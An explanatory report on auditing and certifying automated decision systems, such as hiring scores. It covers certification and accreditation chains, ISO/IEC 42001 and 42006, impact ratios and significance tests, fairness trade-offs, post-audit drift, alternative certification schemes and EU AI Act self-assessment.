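# Auditing and certifying automated decision systems: what private certification can and cannot guarantee

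## What an audit, a standard and a certificate are

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that influences one. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, lenders to decide on loans, hospitals to select patients for treatment, and public agencies to choose which welfare claims to investigate. The people affected can seldom inspect the software. Private auditors and certification bodies now offer to inspect it, often for a fee from the company that built it or uses it. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a report. Certification adds a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a named standard.

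Suppose an employer (the deployer) buys software from a company (the vendor) that scores applicants for warehouse jobs from 0 to 100, and rejects everyone below 60. The vendor's website displays a certificate from an outside firm. An applicant who scored 58 might take the certificate to mean that the score treats women and men alike, or that it predicts who will do the job well. Either could be right, but the firm may also have never run the software and confirmed only that the vendor keeps a register of risks and reviews it every quarter. To find out, the applicant would need to know which standard the firm used, what it examined and when, and whether anyone had checked the firm.

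The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, attributes the demand for audits to differences in what people know about a system. The developer knows more than the company that buys the system, and the buyer knows more than the public or the regulator. A specialist can reduce these differences by examining the system and reporting the findings, but the report helps only readers who can tell what the specialist examined.

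### From standard to accreditation

Certification starts with a standard, a document that sets criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which adapts the methods of financial auditing to software, asks for criteria definite enough that an auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. "The vendor shall compare pass rates for women and men every year and report the result" meets that requirement, while "The tool shall be fair" is too vague. Whoever writes the checkable criterion decides what fairness will mean for the audit before it begins.

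A certification body then audits the client against the standard. Its staff read documents, interview employees and sometimes test the software. They note where the evidence falls short, and the body issues a certificate if the client closes the gaps.

An accreditation body in turn examines whether the certification body is competent and impartial enough to issue certificates. Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) explains that accreditation bodies that have passed a review by their peers recognise each other's work, so that an accredited result in one country counts in another. Global ACI took over this system on 1 January 2026, replacing the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a web page from the International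 Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists laboratories, inspection bodies and biobanks within its remit, as well as certification bodies.

Of the organisations in this chain, only the certification body examines the hiring score. The accreditation body vouches for the certification body's competence, and other accreditation bodies vouch for the accreditation body. Any assurance the chain provides about the score therefore depends on what the certification body's staff read, asked and tested.

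A certificate can also be issued without an agreed standard or any check on the auditor. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that, outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, auditors of algorithms could enter the market with no assurance of their quality, and that it was unclear which standards they should follow. The regulators thought that an audit without agreed standards can give "only advice".

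That was in 2022, and the chain for AI still has gaps. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes a strong case that certification lets governments, businesses and the public trust that a system has met agreed thresholds of safety and fairness, but it acknowledges that the international accreditation networks do not yet cover AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and that over half did not specify who the auditor would be. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a named quality standard before they may work. About two thirds of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals, so the review's figures reflect the state of the research better than the state of the market.

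Credentials for auditors of the most advanced general-purpose models are still at the proposal stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a programme of tiered certifications for individual auditors and possibly accreditation for their firms. (This is a looser use of "accreditation" than the formal check on a certification body.) It also warns that auditors who fear liability may reasonably turn down the riskiest systems, where an outside check would be most useful.

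### Who audits, and what they examine

Practitioners sort audits by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In a second-party audit, someone with a stake in the company's product, typically a customer, does the examining. For example, the warehouse employer might send its own analysts to test the vendor's score before buying. In a third-party audit, which certification requires, the auditor is outside the relationship between customer and supplier.

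Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, observe that lawmakers and companies use "risk assessment", "conformity assessment", "compliance" and "auditing" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell internal control from external. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* counts an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the company, or if the company pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, such as a rule against selling the client other services. Under this definition, an outside contractor without those safeguards is not independent, and is classed with the company's own staff. The framework comes from people who have carried out bias audits in New York, so they know the practical difficulties and also have a stake in the trade.

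Even an independent auditor may never examine the software, because the framework allows two approaches. In direct assessment, the auditor gets access to the model and runs the tests. In indirect verification, the company runs its own tests and submits the evidence, and the auditor judges whether the procedures and records are good enough. Indirect verification costs less at scale, particularly when the company has a capable internal team, but it offers weaker protection against rubber-stamping. Readers of a certificate should want to know which approach was used, since a review of the company's paperwork could miss an error in its test data.

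Certificates also differ in what they cover. Some cover an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews through which it handles a subject such as AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI, works this way. The vendor of the hiring score could earn such a certificate even if the score performed badly, provided that the vendor had sound procedures for finding and handling the problem. A product certificate is closer to what the applicant probably had in mind, because the auditor checks one system, ideally one version of it, against criteria for that system. The narrowest statement covers a single test result, for example that women in a particular group of applicants, over a particular period, passed at 91% of the rate of men. New York City's law on hiring tools requires audits that produce results of this type.

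Anyone with the same data can check a narrow result, but it covers only one component. US federal guidance on hiring starts with the combined effect of every step that leads to a job offer, and ordinarily examines the individual steps only if the whole process shows a problem. If a software score favoured nobody but the interview after it heavily favoured men, an audit of the score would not detect the bias.

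### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

The usual bias measure for hiring tools, the impact ratio, requires only the number of applicants in each group and the number the tool passes. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces federal law against employment discrimination, set the customary threshold in guidelines adopted jointly with other federal bodies. Under this four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group.

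Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for the warehouse jobs, and the tool passes 50 men and 39 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.39, so the impact ratio for women is 0.39/0.50, or 0.78, which is below the 0.80 threshold. If the tool had passed one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, which meets the threshold.

A result that turns on a single applicant invites the question of chance, and the two-proportion significance test addresses it. The test asks how large a gap luck alone would tend to produce if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and r for the selection rate of everyone together. Then

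z = (r₁ − r₂) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The denominator is the typical size of a gap that arises by chance. By convention, analysts call a difference significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen by chance alone about one time in twenty. Here r is 89/200, or 0.445, and the denominator is about 0.070, so z is 0.11/0.070, or about 1.6, and the gap is not significant.

Now suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool passes 500 of the men and 390 of the women. The rates and the ratio are the same as before, but the typical gap due to chance falls to 0.022, and z rises to about 4.9. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a million tries. Two auditors could therefore report the same 0.78 on very different evidence, and readers can't tell which case applies if the certificate gives the ratio without the numbers of applicants.

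The agencies knew this. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a commentary on the guidelines, they call four-fifths a "rule of thumb" and explain that they preferred it to significance tests because those tests often miss large real differences in small samples. They also give cases where the rule misleads. If an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but four hires are too few to support a conclusion. In another example, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, well above four-fifths. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

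In large samples, a difference can be statistically significant even if many people would consider it trivial. With 10,000 applicants in each group, for example, pass rates of 50% and 48% give a z of 2.8. Under the guidelines, a gap too small to breach the four-fifths rule therefore counts as adverse impact only if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A ratio below 0.8 leads the agencies to ask for proof that the procedure is valid, such as a study showing that scores predict job performance, but it does not establish that the employer broke the law.

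The rule's legal standing has become uncertain. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, the US Justice Department's legal advisers concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they attach liability to unequal effects whatever the employer intended, and so push employers to take race into account to avoid liability. They left room for statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face claims over unequal effects. Since then OPM, the federal personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports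 that the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the rescission is projected to take effect in January 2027 and that, according to the EEOC, it would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Auditors can still compute impact ratios, but it is unclear whether the EEOC, the main federal enforcer, will treat a ratio of 0.78 as evidence of discrimination.

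### Why no certificate can cover every meaning of fairness

The impact ratio takes no account of whether the tool is right about anyone. Other measures do, and they conflict with one another. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups: similar shares of those who received it did reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because four quantities obey an identity:

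FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people the tool flags who have the outcome. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags.

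The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome gives the false positive rate.

In a hypothetical hiring example, the outcome is "would do the job well" and a flag means the applicant passes. The tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in both groups, and the groups' base rates are 0.5 and 0.3.

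| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, the tool passes | 300 | 180 |
| Would not do the job well | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, the tool passes | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An auditor would find that a pass is equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of those who pass in each group are suitable for the job. The tool also rejects 40% of suitable applicants in each group. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to pass as one from group B, and the impact ratio is 0.6, well under four-fifths. All these findings are correct, so an honest certifier could issue or refuse a certificate on the same data, depending on which measure the standard specifies.

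Adjusting the tool to reduce one kind of unfairness increases another. To lower group A's false positive rate to 0.17 while keeping passes equally reliable, the vendor would have to reject 74% of group A's capable applicants instead of 40%.

The COMPAS data show the same effect. In Chouldechova's sample of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and equal PPV and FNR, the identity gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because the tool also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

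The recorded outcomes may themselves be biased. If police arrest one group more readily, or supervisors rate it more harshly, part of the difference in base rates comes from that bias. This is a serious problem with the data, and an auditor should investigate it. But the conflict remains, because the auditor must calculate error rates from some record of outcomes, and the identity holds for any such record.

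Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result for tools that output probabilities. They set three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same real likelihood in each group, people who have the outcome should receive the same average score in every group, and so should people who lack it. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and even a tool that nearly meets them must be close to one of those two cases. The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges, so an employer cannot escape the problem by giving up software. Whoever writes a standard therefore has to choose among the measures, and a certifier who calls a tool "free of bias" without naming a measure is promising something impossible outside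 those two cases.

### Four ways a system changes after its audit

Even a well-chosen measure belongs to the system as it stood when the auditor tested it. Its behaviour can change afterwards in four ways.

Results can change when different people apply. Suppose the warehouse employer runs a recruitment drive that brings in 50 more women, most of them new to the work, and the tool passes 10 of them. Women's selection rate falls from 39 in 100 to 49 in 150, and the impact ratio drops from 0.78 to 0.65, although the software is unchanged. Under the EEOC guidelines, a larger gap may not count as adverse impact when special recruiting has made the pool atypical. Accuracy can also change. If a tool's false positive and false negative rates stay at 0.4 while the share of capable applicants drops from 50% to 30%, the share of passes that go to capable people falls from 60% to 39%.

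The vendor may retrain the model on newer data. The same application can then receive a different score, even though the employer still sees the same product under the same name. An impact ratio calculated before the retraining measures the earlier version.

The deployer may change a threshold or a setting. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, and one cutoff passes 50% of men and 39% of women, then a stricter cutoff that passes 10% of men will pass about 6% of women, a ratio of 0.59. A looser cutoff that passes 90% of men will bring the ratio up to 0.94. A vendor who tests at the loose cutoff can truthfully report a result that an employer with a strict cutoff would not get. The cutoff mattered for COMPAS too. Chouldechova found that its high-risk ratings were equally reliable across the two groups only at cutoffs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale. How the employer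 uses the score also matters. Under the guidelines, evidence good enough to justify a pass/fail screen may not justify ranking applicants with the same procedure.

Finally, the vendor may replace an underlying model. Many products now use a general-purpose language model from another company, and when that company retires a version, the vendor has to move to the next. The warehouse employer might notice only a line in the release notes. A certificate for the vendor's management system can stay valid throughout, because the auditor examined the procedure for handling such replacements, not the model itself. Whether a product certificate stays valid depends on whether the certifier tied it to a version and whether anyone has to tell the certifier about the switch.

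## Certifying an organisation or a system: ISO/IEC 42001 and its alternatives

In December 2023 two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. Any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI can seek a certificate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged as an Indian standard. The standard leaves most decisions about a particular system to the organisation that applies it.

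The company that sells the warehouse hiring score also sells a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. The vendor wants a certificate because a large customer has asked for one.

### Choosing the scope and the controls

Under ISO (2023), the vendor first sets the boundaries of the management system to be certified. It must consider its own circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, and put the scope in writing. The vendor could include the chatbot team and leave out the hiring score. It could then truthfully display an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its website, but an applicant rejected by the score would learn nothing about the score from the certificate. Anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope statement first.

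If the score is in scope, the vendor writes risk criteria, which are its own rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For each risk, it then assesses the consequences for the company, individuals and society, estimates how likely they are, and compares the result with the criteria. One such risk could be that the score rejects capable women more often than capable men.

In a separate impact assessment, the vendor must work out how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. One foreseeable misuse would be an employer ranking applicants by a score built as a pass/fail screen. The vendor must document the results and take them into account in its risk assessment, but it decides which outsiders, if any, may see them.

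Next the vendor chooses controls, the measures it will take against the risks, and compares them with the 38 reference controls listed in an annex to the standard. It records its choices in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each control. The vendor may drop a listed control that its risk assessment shows to be unnecessary, and it may add controls of its own. Designated managers then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

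The vendor wrote those risk criteria itself. Suppose they treat an impact ratio below 0.6 as unacceptable, and the vendor measures 0.65 for women. If it records the figure and a manager accepts the remaining risk, the vendor has followed the procedure. Its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, so an auditor could object to a gap that the vendor knew to be unlawful. But US agencies are retreating from their own four-fifths rule, so the auditor would have little basis for an objection.

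### Two audit stages, then a visit each year

The certification body audits the company in two stages. In stage 1, its auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, they look for evidence that staff do what the documents prescribe. According to Aona's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template*, a guide from a software vendor, auditors request the statement of applicability early, plan the audit around it, and sample the evidence behind the controls it lists.

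One of the 38 controls, for example, requires a company to define how it verifies and validates its AI system. An auditor might pick the March release of the hiring score and ask for the test plan, the results and the name of the person who approved the release. The auditor could also ask for minutes of management reviews, internal audit reports, training records and the file of corrective actions. If the March release skipped its tests, the auditor records a nonconformity. The certifier withholds the certificate until it has verified the vendor's fix for a major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan to correct a minor one.

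The evidence may or may not include source code and raw data. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers (ISO, 2025), requires the certification body to ask before the audit whether the client intends to withhold anything confidential. If the certification body decides it can't audit the management system adequately without that material, the audit must wait until the client grants access. Auditors have no general duty to run the model, even when they have full access.

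The certificate normally lasts three years. IAS (2021), a US accreditation body, specifies a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year except in renewal years, with the first no more than 12 months after the decision to certify. According to *The Three-Year Certification Cycle*, by the certifier Amtivo, surveillance auditors check earlier nonconformities and any new activities, and the renewal audit is about as detailed as stage 2.

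A vendor that retrains its model every month could release a dozen versions between two audit visits. During that time, the standard requires the vendor to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. The accompanying guidance also recommends monitoring for drift in the system's performance, which can happen when the incoming data change even if the model doesn't. But the vendor may never hear of a change on the employer's side, such as a recruitment drive or a stricter cutoff. The standard also covers organisations that use AI, so the employer could apply for its own certificate, but the vendor's certificate doesn't require the employer to have one.

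### No required bias test and no threshold

The words "bias" and "fairness" appear in the guidance on how to implement the 38 controls, but not in the controls themselves. Under this guidance, a company that has chosen fairness as an objective should build it into data collection, training and testing, for instance by requiring its developers to use a particular tool against unwanted bias. The guidance on data quality recommends considering the effect of bias and adjusting the model and data until performance and fairness "are acceptable for the use case", but leaves the company to decide what is acceptable.

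The vendor has to consider this guidance when it implements a control, but it need not explain in its statement of applicability why it left any of the guidance out. This is unfortunate because much of the guidance is good. It covers known bias problems in the data, acceptable error rates and the demographic groups the system applies to. A vendor that followed all of it would already have most of what an outside bias auditor needs.

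The guidance does include an example of a performance threshold, in which a company might choose the F1 score and set a minimum value for the system to reach. The F1 score combines the share of the tool's passes that go to suitable people with the share of suitable people it passes. In the hiring example, both shares were 0.6 in groups A and B, so the F1 score is 0.6 for each group and for everyone together. A vendor with a minimum of 0.55 would record a success, even though the tool passes 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.6.

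Bright Defense, which sells help with certification, acknowledges in *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?* that the standard does not certify an individual model as unbiased or free of error. Every accredited certificate should carry a similar warning, because ISO/IEC 42006 requires it to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A vendor that advertised its hiring score as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" would contradict that statement.

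Certification can, however, hold a company to a test it has promised to run. If the vendor's validation plan includes comparing women's and men's pass rates before each release, the auditor can ask for the comparisons, and a missing one is a nonconformity. An employer concerned about bias would do well to ask for that plan and the statement of applicability. The certificate has to identify which version of the statement it is based on, so a customer can check that they have the same version. SAP, the German business software company, publishes its statement.

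### Rules for the certifier

Before July 2025, bodies that certified AI management systems worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. Since then, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements specific to AI. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, explains that the standard covers staff competence in detail because the market for certifying AI management systems is new.

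An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and, within the last five years, spent ten days on management system audits or taken part in three. The team as a whole must know about impact assessment, data quality and bias, and be able to identify which part of the management system failed when there are signs of serious harm to people. One year of AI-related work is not much experience for judging whether a validation plan suits a model, though a team can pool its knowledge.

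The requirements for team leaders are looser for now. A leader should have taken part in three audits of AI management systems, but until the end of 2027 three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, are accepted instead. Without an exception like this, a new market would have had no qualified leaders. As a result, someone leading an AI audit in 2026 may have audit experience only in information security.

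Audit time determines how much an auditor can sample. ISO/IEC 42006 has a mandatory annex for calculating it and a second annex of worked examples. India's accreditation body, NABCB, requires certifiers to use both annexes and to calculate separate durations for initial, surveillance, renewal and special audits (*Accreditation Criteria for Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)*, 2026). The calculation takes account of whether the client produces, provides or uses AI, or combines these roles. Certifiers may not do preliminary work for a client if that work would justify a shorter audit.

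The general standard was already fairly strict on impartiality. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that sets the two standards side by side, includes the general standard's bans on selling management system consultancy and on carrying out internal audits for certified clients. A certifier that has done a company's internal audits should wait two years before certifying that company. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the consultancy ban to information security, data protection and risk management, and stops certifiers from getting round the ban on internal audits by calling them "inspections" or "assessments". An auditor may tell the hiring vendor that its bias testing could be better, but may not recommend a specific method. Certifiers may not outsource the work to another organisation and need insurance or an equivalent in proportion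 to their clients' turnover, but the client still pays the certifier.

### Accredited certifiers and certificate holders

National accreditation bodies already accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, although the international networks do not yet cover AI, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* acknowledged. The Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier for the standard, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft (Sartoretto, 2025, *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*). The German certifier DQS (2026) obtained accreditation from the US body ANAB in February 2026. The next month, BSI (2026) added ANAB accreditation to its British and Dutch accreditations and said it was the first certifier to hold all three. LRQA has British accreditation, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports accreditation from Italy's Accredia.

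Unaccredited certifiers also sell certificates. In Sartoretto's article, Jose Costa of MHM Advisory warned about cheap offers from firms whose competence and impartiality no one has checked. Costa competes with those firms, but his warning is sound because only accredited certifiers have had to show that their auditors meet the requirements above.

The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to establish. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a chart of ISO's yearly count, does not include the standard. It covers 16 others, from ISO 9001 on quality management, with about 1.47 million certificates, to an oil and gas industry standard with 26.

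Known holders range from AI developers to public bodies. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* dates the certificate of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to January 2025, and also mentions IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, lists a certificate, and Workday, whose hiring software is the subject of a US lawsuit, also holds one. Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023* presents Dubai Police as a client of the certifier. The same standard can apply to a police force and a maker of call-centre software, which use AI for very different purposes, because it leaves the choice of risks and controls to each organisation.

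European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and SIST (2026) issued the Slovenian edition. Adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act.

### Guidance on impacts and on bias

ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, is one of two other ISO/IEC documents that supply detail missing from ISO/IEC 42001. It explains how to carry out an impact assessment, including when to do one, whom to consider, what to record and how to keep it up to date. The hiring vendor could use it to structure the assessment that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

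ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias in machine learning models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, as the hiring score does. These apply across a system's life and include collecting more representative data, changing how the model learns and changing how developers process its output.

Neither document is the basis for its own certificate. ISO/IEC 42005 consists of recommendations, so an auditor has no requirements to check against. The bias specification describes techniques but sets no limit on how large a difference between groups may remain, and a certifier would need such a limit to pass or fail the hiring score. A company can still adopt either document as an internal rule, and the auditor can then check whether the company follows it. ISO/IEC 42006 lists ISO/IEC 42005 and an older technical report on bias among the documents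 audit teams should know, but it does not list the bias specification.

### Schemes that examine a system

The Standards Council of Canada piloted both kinds of certification before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. One track assessed organisations against a draft of the standard. The other reviewed individual AI products and services under the rules for product certification, to see how an organisation's controls related to evidence about what it sold. According to Sartoretto, the council concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general", and that in higher-risk settings certifiers should combine it with sector schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as already happens in food safety and forestry. The council's view of the standard's limits is more persuasive because it accredits certifiers and so has reason to promote the standard.

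Several certification schemes now examine AI systems more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but none has become the norm for hiring or lending. IEEE CertifAIEd, from the engineers' association IEEE, applies criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias to a particular product. Trained assessors review the developer's evidence. For bias, they examine how the developer identifies and handles unfair differences, but the criteria set no ratio that every product must reach.

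Canada's CAN/DGSI 101 began in 2019 as a national standard for the ethical design and use of automated decision systems. It fits the hiring score better than a general AI standard does, because it covers systems that make or support decisions about people. Most of its requirements still concern what the company does, such as assessing risks, assigning oversight and monitoring the system, so an assessor can find that a company complies without applying a prescribed measure of how outcomes differ between groups.

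AI Verify, from Singapore's government, gives companies software for testing their own models. It combines a questionnaire about procedures with technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness. The fairness tests compare results between groups, which none of the other schemes here does as standard. However, the company chooses the fairness measure, and there is no pass mark. The Singaporean authorities caution that a tested system may still be biased.

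In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that links certification to insurance, launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Outside auditors review the safeguards of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make its agent leak data, give dangerous advice or produce biased answers. These tests suit a customer-service agent, but they don't show whether a hiring score disadvantages one group overall, which is the main question for such a system. Each rejection can look reasonable even when women pass at 78% of the rate of men.

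| Scheme | Object | Examiner | Group outcomes | Duration | Trigger for a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Certification body, accredited or not | Only if the company's own plan includes them | Three years | Yearly surveillance; the company reassesses risk after significant changes |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product | Trained assessors | Evidence on bias, with no universal ratio | As stated on the certificate | Renewal |
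| CAN/DGSI 101 | The design and use of a decision system | The organisation or an outside assessor | No prescribed measure | No built-in expiry | The organisation's own monitoring |
| AI Verify | A model and the procedures around it | Usually the company itself | Yes, with a measure the company chooses | A report on the version tested | The company's decision |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its safeguards | Outside auditors and testers | Biased answers, not selection rates | One year | Tests every quarter |

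AIUC-1's shorter cycle suits any product that changes often better than a three-year certificate does. A quarterly test would cover many of the model replacements that a yearly visit misses, though it would detect only the failures on the testers' list.

A company can also combine the two approaches. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier to use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence instead of repeating the same checks. For the hiring score, a product auditor could rely on the certificate for the vendor's record-keeping and spend the time saved on selection rates.

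Research on audits of whole systems has so far made little use of standards like these. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, with other systems or with their surroundings. Under 5% of those, or two documents at most, used such standards. The reviewers searched in November 2024, less than a year after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, and excluded ISO and IEEE standards themselves, so the figure is very weak evidence of how many companies have sought certificates since.

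They also found that many documents intended as audits of a system covered only the accuracy of the model inside it. A certifier who did the same with the hiring score would test its predictions but not the employer's cutoff or the interview that follows.

### Whether management-system certificates change conduct

The first argument for certifying the organisation is that AI products change often, and each new version needs another bias test. A company with a working management system assigns someone to order that test, keeps a record of the last one and sets a date for managers to review both. It also needs a way for outsiders to report harm, as one of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 requires. If an applicant complains or a regulator investigates, the company's records can show which model was in use and who approved it, and few product-testing schemes produce records this full.

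The vendor with the impact ratio of 0.65 and the signed acceptance of risk weighs against this. Its records are complete and its managers meet every quarter, but women still pass at about two thirds of the rate of men. Supporters can fairly reply that an unmeasured gap would be worse, since no one could be held to account for it, but the standard does not require the vendor to measure the gap.

Older management-system standards offer some evidence on which side is right. ISO 14001, on environmental management, also certifies procedures and sets no limit on pollution. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, compared certified and uncertified plants among more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. The certified plants cut their emissions more, even after accounting for earlier emissions and compliance records. The study tried to correct for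 the possibility that managers who volunteer for certification may already have been planning to cut emissions, but no such correction is perfect.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied the effects of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. The gains were clearest in the business results that a quality system is meant to improve, rather than in worker safety, which was nobody's main reason for adopting the standard.

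Averages also don't show which companies changed only their paperwork. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that the official procedures were often detached from daily work. A customer could not have told from the certificates which organisations took the standard seriously.

These results support a modest case for ISO/IEC 42001. Certified plants improved on something that the law already required them to measure and that inspectors could check. Hiring vendors are seldom in that position. If a vendor's plan includes pass rates by group, yearly audits give its managers a reason to keep measuring them and to explain a bad figure. If the plan omits them, the studies give little reason to expect the gap between men and women to shrink, because a company can run an excellent management system for years without calculating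 that gap.

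## The EU AI Act: self-assessment, notified bodies and systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires several things that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to a company's discretion. A vendor of hiring software will have to examine its data for bias, keep a technical file and monitor the product after selling it. In most cases the vendor will also judge for itself whether it has complied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, so no hiring tool has to meet them yet.

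### From a CV to a CE mark

Suppose the vendor of the warehouse score releases a European version that scores CVs from 0 to 100. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems count as high-risk, including employment, which covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's online edition of the high-risk rules, includes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence the decision. The CV tool can't qualify because the exception never applies to software that profiles people, and scoring candidates from their personal data is profiling.

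A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. Its vendor would have to document the reasoning and register the tool in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the 2026 amendment kept it in a shorter form.

For the CV tool, the vendor must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, give employers usable instructions and make human oversight possible. The tool must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. As evidence, the technical file records what the tool is for, where the training data came from, how the vendor tested it, how accurate it is for particular groups and which changes the vendor plans to make.

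The vendor then assesses itself under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, which is less than a page long. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines the technical file to judge whether the tool complies, and checks that its development process and monitoring match the file. Nobody outside the company takes part, and the procedure itself requires no new test. Afterwards the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool. It must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years.

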